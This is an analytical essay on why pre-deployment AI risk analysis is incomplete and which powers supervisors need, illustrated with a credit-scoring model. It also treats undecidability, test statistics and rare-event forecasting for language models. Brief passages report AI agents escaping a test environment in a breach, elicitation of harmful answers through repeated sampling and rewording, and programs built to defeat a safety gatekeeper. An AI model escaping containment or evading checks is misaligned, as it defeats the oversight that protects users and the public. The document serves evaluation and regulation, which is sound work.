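# The limits of analysing AI risks before deployment, and the choice of powers for supervisors

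## Risk analysis before deployment and the tools of supervision

In a risk analysis before deployment, the maker or user of a system studies the harm it may do before putting it to work. Engineers have long analysed nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices this way. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have turned to the same method for artificial intelligence (AI), as Kaminski describes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023).

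Two claims about risk analysis before deployment are in dispute. The first is that such an analysis will always omit some significant harm, or include it without a sound estimate of how likely or how bad it is. The second is that, because some risks will come to light only in use, lawmakers should decide in advance which powers and tools supervising authorities will have when that happens. Krafft, Zweig and König make one such proposal in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, where they use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts applications by risk, to match regulatory instruments to applications.

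*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) uses the example of a lender that scores loan applicants. A bank of this kind has records of past borrowers' incomes and debts, and of whether each borrower repaid. A training program searches these records for a rule that estimates an applicant's probability of default from their details. That rule is the learned model, and the bank lends to people whose estimate is low enough.

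If the bank buys the model from a software company, the company is the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that builds its own model is both. The distinction matters because the two parties know different things. The US standards agency NIST notes in *Framing Risk* (2023) that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not consider.

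### Risk and the steps of analysing it

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act defines it in nearly these words (European Commission, *Article 3*), but doesn't specify how to combine the two. Many people multiply them, but Kaplan and Garrick (1981) thought this misleading in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Suppose one fault in the bank's model is certain to cost each of 1,000 borrowers 100 euros, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing the bank 100 million. Multiplying gives 100,000 euros for both, yet hardly anyone would treat the two faults alike.

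Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the parts separate. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Probability here means a degree of confidence based on evidence. It need not be an observed frequency, so an analyst can give a probability for an event that has never happened. The reliability of that probability depends on the evidence behind it.

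In practice, the three questions are part of a longer procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out its stages following ISO 31000, the general international standard on managing risk. The first stage is planning, in which the bank writes down what the model is for, which loans and applicants it covers, and how much risk the bank will accept. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) advises analysts to begin with a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. In the bank's case, an applicant gives correct details, receives a sound estimate, gets the loan and repays it.

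To identify risks, the bank looks for ways the system could depart from the plan. The model may rate people as safe who then cannot pay, or turn away people who would have paid. Its mistakes may fall mostly on one group of applicants. A supplier may change the format of a data file so that the model reads every income as zero. The bank then estimates how likely and how serious each problem is. For wrong ratings and their uneven effect on groups, it can hold back some of its old records during training, have the model score those borrowers, and compare the scores with whether they repaid. For the broken data file, it has to rely on engineering judgement.

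The bank next evaluates the risks by comparing its estimates with the limits it set at the start. It then moves to treatment, which Ziosi and colleagues call mitigation. The bank might retrain the model, cap the size of loans that the model alone can grant, or send doubtful cases to a loan officer. The risk that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, so every launched model has some residual risk. NIST notes that users and other affected people bear this risk directly. Monitoring and review continue throughout the procedure, and the bank revisits its estimates as results come in.

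In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. These requirements may include having a procedure for managing risk. A system can pass the assessment and still carry considerable residual risk, because the assessor compares it with the rules, and the rules may not cover every harm.

### What the bank can know, and when

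Gillis and colleagues divide the life of a lending model into three stages. Before training, the bank has a purpose and perhaps some data, but no rule for granting loans. A regulator can already forbid certain inputs or types of model at this stage. After training but before deployment, the bank has a rule but has not yet applied it to real applicants. Anyone with access can test the rule on invented applicants or examine how its decisions would fare in a recession. After deployment, real people apply and some of them default. "Before deployment" here covers the first two stages. In practice, the line between before and after deployment is not always sharp, since developers often test in rounds and try a system on a small scale first.

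Before launch, the bank cannot observe who will apply or how the economy will affect them. Loan records give an idea of how much this can matter. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 134,804 loans issued in 2013 by the American lender LendingClub, then applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. They first measured ranking, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. By this measure the models had not deteriorated, scoring between 0.61 and 0.65 on 2013 loans held out of training and between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans.

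But the default rate was 15.6% among the 2013 loans and 23.3% among the 2016 loans, and the predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A bank that had set interest rates by those probabilities would have charged too little. Shifting all the predictions by one constant removed between 64% and 93% of the error, but the researchers had to calculate that constant from the 2016 default rate, which nobody knew in 2013.

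This does not prove that the economy had worsened, because the public data contain only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date. The later group may therefore hold too many early defaults and too few loans still on course for repayment. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the data cannot identify the cause. The result does show that a model can rank loans as well as before while its probabilities become inaccurate, and that a check of ranking alone would miss this. Any analyst could have listed "defaults rise by half" as a scenario before launch, but it was hard to judge how probable it was. The loan data have no bearing on the separate problem of harms that nobody thought to list.

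In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) note that a model may do worse after launch than it did on past data because of economic cycles, new regulation, changes in the population, or the effects of its own decisions. They compared ways of maintaining a credit model after launch, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Each year the lender could leave the model alone, recalibrate it (adjust the probabilities but keep the ranking), retrain it, or do both. Intervening only when the data had shifted enough cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss in ranking accuracy. The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

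Repairs of this sort depend on knowing who defaulted. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives loan default as an example of an outcome that becomes known only months after the decision. In the meantime, engineers watch for changes in the applications, such as a rise in average debt, but these signals correlate only weakly with real losses in accuracy. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so some of the model's errors stay hidden even after deployment.

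### Complete and partial analyses

A complete risk analysis lists every significant harm and bounds how likely and how severe each one is. It covers only significant harms because a requirement to list every harm would be absurd. Kaplan likewise wanted all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". The analysis needs bounds rather than exact figures. A bank, for example, need not predict next year's default rate, but it does need a defensible upper limit.

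The complaint that no analysis can meet such a standard is older than AI regulation. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American assessment of nuclear power plants, objected that infinitely many things can go wrong, so any finite list would leave out scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted that the critics had a point about the method, and gave two replies.

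One proposal is to add a category called "other" to the list, covering every scenario not named elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete and lets analysts address the worry about missing scenarios by estimating the category's probability. They always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own line. The value of that evidence depends on the track record, and forty years without a surprise is real evidence. For a model that has not launched, the category acknowledges the unknown risks, but there is no such record to help estimate their probability, and it is hard to see what upper limit an analyst could put on the severity of a harm that nobody has described.

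In their second reply, Kaplan and Garrick addressed the critics' conclusion that society should not build reactors. They argued that any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete in the same way, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option over another. Similarly, if the bank gives up the model, loan officers will decide, and they also make mistakes that no list of risks would include. This argument seems right, but the unlisted risks may not be equally large on both sides. The bank has had far more time to discover the faults of a method it has used for twenty years than those of a model from last month.

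So a partial analysis can be worth having. If the bank discovers before launch that the model reads a missing income as zero, it can fix the fault before it harms any applicant. A written estimate is also useful later. If the bank recorded an expected default rate of 16%, both it and its supervisor can see that an actual rate of 23% is well above what was expected. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt takes resources away from more serious risks.

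Forgetting what a risk analysis leaves out is dangerous because the gaps are unlikely to be random. Kaminski argues that risk-based regulation works best for harms that are easy to quantify and struggles with others. It also tends to assume that the technology will be used, so it directs effort toward fixing the technology rather than asking whether anyone should use it at all. A bank may therefore estimate its credit losses precisely but barely consider the humiliation of an applicant who is refused credit when no one can explain why.

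### The tools of supervision

A supervisory authority is a public body that checks whether providers and deployers follow the law and can act against those that don't. For a bank, this may be the banking regulator. Each supervisory tool combines a legal power with the technical means to use it. A right to inspect a bank's model is of little use if the authority has no staff who can run it.

Supervisors have four kinds of tools. With the first, they obtain information. For example, the authority can order the bank to hand over its monthly figures for approvals and defaults. Much of this information may come from post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of data on how a system performs once it is in use. With the second, they test the system. The authority's own staff might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores. With the third,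 they intervene. The authority can make the bank correct the model, restrict it (for example to loans below a certain sum), or withdraw it. With the fourth, they punish breaches, for example by fining a bank that ignored warnings in its own data.

Supervisors use orders to stop faulty models and fines to punish, so an authority with only one of these powers will sometimes lack the one it needs. Neither power compensates a borrower whom the model has harmed. Kaminski notes that risk regulation typically does not provide for compensating the injured, and victims may have to go to court.

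Risks that escape analysis are a reason for lawmakers to settle these powers in advance only if the resulting harms are serious, the authority can notice them in time, and powers improvised afterwards would come too late or work less well. These are questions of fact, and the answers may differ between a credit model and a chatbot. But an authority would need some of these powers even if a complete analysis were possible, because a bank can write an excellent analysis and then ignore it.

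### Approval before use and supervision during use

One of two common positions on this problem is that a provider or deployer should obtain approval before using a system in any matter of consequence. Gillis and colleagues cite scholars who want firms to show that their models are fair before they may deploy them, much as drug makers need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The most obvious reason is that a check before launch can prevent harm that a later check would find only after people had suffered it.

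Gillis and colleagues add a reason for analysis before deployment that is specific to algorithms. A regulator can describe and test a trained model before it is used on any applicant, whereas nobody can write out in full how a loan officer will decide next year's cases. Testing the model also lets the authority judge the bank on what it controls. If the authority looks only at defaults, it may punish a careful lender for a recession, or spare a reckless one that was lucky.

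The other position is that the authority should concentrate on systems in use. Inspecting a complex model and its training data takes considerable resources, and most models may never cause the trouble that the inspector is looking for. Measuring actual outcomes often takes fewer, and helps the authority send its scarce staff to the cases where something has gone wrong. The German financial supervisor BaFin took roughly this position in 2021. It examined decision-making algorithms and raised objections where needed, but did not generally approve them. It made an exception for the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they must hold, and examined whether the models' method, calibration and validation were appropriate.

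Mixed arrangements like this are common. Carmakers must certify a new model before production, and regulators can still order a recall once the cars are on the road. American banking also has a mixed arrangement. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. According to the summary in *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before first use and monitor it afterwards, with exceptions for urgent business needs if other controls are in place. The guidance covers learned credit scores. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based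 Approach* notes.

Gillis and colleagues find that uncertainty about the future can be a reason to examine a model itself rather than rely on its outcomes, even though the missing facts arrive only during use. When later applicants closely resemble those in the training data, outcomes are a fair guide to how the lender behaved, and checking them may be enough if the penalties are effective. But if much remains uncertain at launch, outcomes depend more on luck, so the authority has more reason to examine the model and what the lender knew when choosing it.

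## What proofs and test counts can show

Examiners can assess a model before launch by reasoning about its code, running it on test cases, or both. Reasoning can in principle cover every input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Mathematicians have found limits on both methods. These limits affect how much an authority should infer from a certificate or a set of passed tests, but they don't show that nobody can establish the safety of an advanced AI system in advance, as some writers conclude.

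### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that can correctly tell whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no such method exists.

Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when run on its own code. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is run on its own code, either output from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

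Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but waiting can't show that a program will never halt, because one that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) explains that the theorem covers any property of a program's inputs and outputs that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide such a property for every program. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check. Safety is mostly a matter of what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

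Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each may run. Programs must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Take any computation that may or may not end, and write a program that runs it and then opens the safe. The program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A gatekeeper who could confirm every safe program could therefore confirm that a computation never ends whenever that is true. Running this check alongside the computation would always settle the question, because either the computation would end or the check would confirm that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

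Such programs can be short and readable. One example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Tests of up to a million steps revealed nothing wrong with the program, but nobody could certify it without proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle proves that this asymmetry is general. A finite record can confirm any violation of a prohibition, since it is enough to run the program until it opens the safe, but no method can confirm every compliant program. For two other kinds of rule, no general method can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violations. One is confidentiality, which requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. The other is a duty to answer every request eventually.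 A request that has waited an hour may still be answered, and a program that has answered every request so far may fail to answer a later one.

Evidence can confirm a claim only if a finite record of visible events is enough to settle it. This helps people who write rules see which requirements can be checked. For example, an authority can confirm from a log that a program published a signed statement before it acted, but not that the program will never do harm.

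### What the theorem leaves open

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can keep certifying a truly general AI as safe while it continues to change itself. How far such arguments apply depends on the system, because the theorems concern a single method that must work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains how a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. The usual tool is an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. Suppose a bank's software may grant at most one million euros of loans a day without a human decision. The day's total starts at zero, and the software adds a loan only if the new total stays within the limit. This proves, without checking applications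 one by one, that the total never exceeds one million euros, however many people apply.

A gatekeeper can also accept only programs of a form that is easy to check. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which admits small programs into the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones too. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on tiny artificial systems, the crudest safe list admitted 72% of the permitted systems when they had three states and 47% when they had five.

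If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running the program in isolation for T steps and watching. No method that is always right can be much quicker, because a program can run the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method finishes early enough to leave time for that, its verdict is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that simulated the full time limit was right at every limit tried, and every faster one was wrong every time.

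Real computers are finite, but that doesn't help much. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so in principle someone could check them all. Kang and Kim point out that real machines have billions of bits, which makes such a check far from feasible. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could escape undecidability by building AI systems that are finite and always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one fixed system but objects that the certificate would not apply to the system after it modified itself.

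A credit model that applies a fixed formula to each application always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from analysing it. An agent that writes and runs its own code is much closer to the case in the theorems. A law that covers both should not treat them as equally impossible to verify.

Ordinary programs may also be easier to check than the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program among the shortest but missed 30.2% of those among the longest. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe programs among the longest, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

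So random programs that misbehave usually do so early. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", and warns that the figures don't describe deployed agents. Real software isn't a random string of instructions, so the percentages mean little outside the experiment. The pattern is mildly reassuring about accidental faults, but offers no reassurance about a program that someone has designed to pass the test.

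### What a safety proof still depends on

According to Kang and Kim, a developer's proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four further conditions hold. The software that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs. The mathematical theory behind the proof must be free of contradictions. The formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by safety. The mathematical model must match the deployed system.

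Proof checkers have bugs. A 2026 release of Lean, a proof-checking language, fixed three flaws that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement. Running a second, independent checker on the same proof reduces this danger. Supervisors also have to assume that the theory behind a proof is consistent, because no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But they have little reason to worry about this assumption, because all proofs in the theory share it and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

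The definition of safety is a more serious problem, because a correct proof can be about the wrong property. A bank might prove that its model never uses an applicant's postcode, but the model could still treat neighbourhoods unequally if it uses the name of the applicant's school, which may carry much the same information.

A mismatch between the model and the system can be just as damaging. In the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, AI agents escaped from a test environment through a software registry that could do more than the testers had assumed. Kang and Kim observe that a proof about the assumed version would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

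No proof within the formal system can settle whether the definition and the model are adequate. People have to judge that by comparing them with the world. These two conditions seem to be better grounds than the halting problem for claiming that risk analysis is incomplete, because they apply even to a simple credit model that always halts.

### Counting clean tests

Most systems reach the market without a safety proof, and the main evidence for their safety is a record of tests. Kang and Kim prove that failing to find faults is not a general proof that there are none, even if the search is improved or guided by AI. A better search finds more faults for the same effort, but any fixed rule for when to stop searching will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. Clean tests can still show that failures are probably rare, and statisticians can calculate how rare.

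Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that such a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If *n* independent and representative tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) derives this result, known as the rule of three, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

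So after 10,000 clean tests, the system may still fail up to 3 times in every 10,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. For a small lender with 200 applications a day, the same bound means at most about one failure every 17 days. To lower the larger service's bound to one failure a day, its developer would need about 30 million clean tests, which equals three days of normal use.

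*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* applies this reasoning to AI agents that may act without supervision once a person has approved ten of their actions in a row. Ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 clean trials. Even then, if the true rate were 0.5%, 1,000 unsupervised actions would bring five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one. A person also reviewed every action in the clean record, and the failure rate without review may be different.

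The two conditions on the tests are hard to meet. Independence means that one result gives no clue to the next, so 10,000 rewordings of a single question are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate questions. Representativeness means that the tests resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. The testers' results differ from this because of their mix of pictures, and more pictures in the same proportions would not help. Even a well-chosen mix can become outdated if the use changes after launch.

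The bound also covers only what the testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of failures in service by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. The projection depends on whether failure means only harmful answers, or also answers that should have been refusals, or gibberish. This arithmetic therefore does not bound Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the harms that nobody has listed.

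In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind, and views testing more favourably than many critics do. For a harm that occurs in 1% of uses, 299 clean prompts meet the 95% standard, and public test sets are often larger than that (AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520). A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer harms. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean run on all 520 prompts should lower their probability for the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the worse rate only when that rate is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000.

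Below that level, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger test sets and look for other evidence, or for tests that better distinguish good models from bad ones. If an attack succeeds nine times in ten against unsafe models and one time in ten against safe ones, a single failed attack would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The success rates are invented for illustration, but the example is a good argument for using skilled testers. To use this method, an evaluator would need to know how often the attack works on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and few such models may be available for the rarest harms.

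### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met an extreme version of this problem decades ago. The target for software that controls an aircraft is around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in detail that testing cannot show that a system meets such targets. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begins with black-box tests, which feed inputs to a system and study the outputs without looking inside. They used a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy of the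 system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Engineers might get a reliable estimate of a program's failure rate with less testing by recording how the rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and projecting the trend forward. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

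Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But programmers often make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one. A bank that uses one model to check another has the same reason to doubt that their failures are independent, particularly if both models learned from the same loan records.

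Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. A computer can run a credit model on a great many invented applications in an hour, but someone must also know the right answer for each test, and it may take years to learn whether a loan was sound. Quick tests work better for faults that are visible at once, such as the model treating a missing income as zero.

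Testing is still worthwhile in general, because few uses of AI need aviation's level of reliability. A bank that can tolerate one wrong score in a thousand can show in an afternoon that it meets this standard, provided it can recognise a wrong score. The problem remains where a single failure could be catastrophic, or where a system has so many users that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures.

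### Forecasting rare behaviour from small test sets

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are in the second position and perhaps the first. They answer billions of queries a day, while a typical test set has hundreds or thousands. Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at this scale. The main reply to pessimism about testing is that counting only passes and failures discards information, some of which better statistics can recover.

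A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has produced a harmless answer may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A thousand harmless answers would look the same on a pass-or-fail test whether the queries' elicitation probabilities were all near zero or some were close to 10%, but the second case is much more worrying.

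Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

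The result is a forecast of the most dangerous query among *n*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight.

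Researchers tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence.

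These results are impressive for such small samples, but the average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts remained fairly accurate in a smaller trial with freely generated answers.

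Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing each request only once can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they made each request once. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

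Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this less safe version, and corrected for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as one thousandth of an answer. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

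An authority could not copy this method with black-box tests alone, because the method needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Angell and colleagues also rely on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong. They tested only single questions, on models that don't reason at length before answering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises the further objection that importance sampling works by causing many failures, and in systems that act in the world, severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. That study instead trains agents so that their worst cases become easier to forecast.

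Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had a language model rephrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another. But when they used estimates for a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, the forecast was close. This is easier than forecasting what new users will ask, because a random split can put versions of the same request on both sides.

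These methods only partly escape Butler and Finelli's argument. They need fewer tests because they assume something about the shape of the extremes, and Butler and Finelli mainly warned that a pattern found in the range people can test may not hold beyond it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the trend to continue and may be right, but it isn't practical to check before launch. It seems reasonable to treat an alarming forecast as a strong reason to delay, and a reassuring one as much weaker evidence that the launch is safe.

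The larger gap is that Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries and kept the kind of query fixed. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may take models into new settings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such shifts, deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. A forecast that is accurate for this month's queries could therefore be badly wrong for next month's, even if the model stays the same.

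Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or from small trial releases, but they acknowledge that a trial release cannot capture changes over time. They also propose running the forecast on live queries during deployment. Developers could then update it as use changed and estimate how much longer the system could run at low risk. A supervisor would need access to the model and a sample of live queries to check the forecast.

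## Risks that depend on use, setting and values

The harm a model will do can't be predicted from its outputs alone, because it also depends on who uses the model and for what, how people respond to it, and what they count as harm. Critics of risk analysis cite each of these factors to argue that analysis before deployment is incomplete, but their arguments are not equally good. Some concern facts that an analyst could find with more effort, and others concern facts that don't exist until the system is in use.

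### The same model in different hands

Suppose one bank uses a credit model only to decide which applications a loan officer reads first. If the model misjudges an applicant, the officer will probably notice. A second bank buys the same model and uses it to refuse people automatically, and a landlord buys the scores to screen tenants. The code and the error rate are the same in all three cases, but the same mistake briefly delays an applicant at the first bank, denies one a loan at the second and denies a prospective tenant a home.

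Which kind of error is worse also depends on the setting. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, note that doctors usually worry more about missing an illness than about a false alarm, and criminal courts more about convicting the innocent. A provider that sells to both therefore can't give a single figure for how serious its errors are. Scale matters too, because a biased loan officer affects only that officer's applicants, while an automated rule is applied to every applicant.

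Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that harm comes from the model, the deployment and the context together, so it can occur when no single part is defective. The argument rests on an analogy with engineering students, who may drop out even when well prepared if a long chain of prerequisites turns one missed course into a delay they can't make up. The data come from universities, so they don't show how often AI systems fail in this way.

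This is a good argument against analysing a model on its own, but a weaker one against analysing it in a particular setting, because each bank can study its own applicants and procedures. NIST described gaps between what providers and deployers know, which make that work harder but not impossible.

### Uses that nobody has listed

A deployer can study a setting only if someone can specify it, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI model that can do many tasks and be built into many products. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argue that checks before release are unlikely to find every catastrophic risk of the most capable models, partly because there are too many possible applications to examine. Some dangers also arise only when the model interacts with other systems and organisations, and others take time to develop, for example when an industry becomes more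 fragile after losing many of its workers.

A model can also become more capable after its release. Users may connect it to new tools, find better ways of prompting it, or build it into an agent that plans and acts. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company that has tested its model raises the number of requests customers may send each hour and changes nothing else. Agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes can now run without a break, and start-ups sell them widely. Political groups then use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

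Analysts can reply that they don't need a list of uses, because many uses draw on the same few abilities. Nobody can list every possible fraud, but a tester can find out whether a model writes convincing messages in another person's voice. Grouping risks by ability makes the task much smaller, but it is less useful for estimating likelihood, which depends on how many people will try the fraud and how well banks and victims defend themselves. The argument from unlisted uses is therefore strong for general-purpose models and fairly weak for a credit model that a bank uses for one declared purpose.

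### People and institutions adapt

Even a system with one purpose can change its surroundings. Orwat and colleagues describe feedback loops in which developers train an algorithm on data about its own earlier decisions. If a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to nearly everyone from one district, the bank will collect almost no repayment records there, and the next version will have little evidence to correct the mistake.

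Applicants may learn which answers raise their score, and companies adapt to regulation too. According to Paz, they reorganise how they make decisions so that a system falls below a legal threshold, or move part of it to another country. A law that classifies systems by risk may therefore change which systems companies build.

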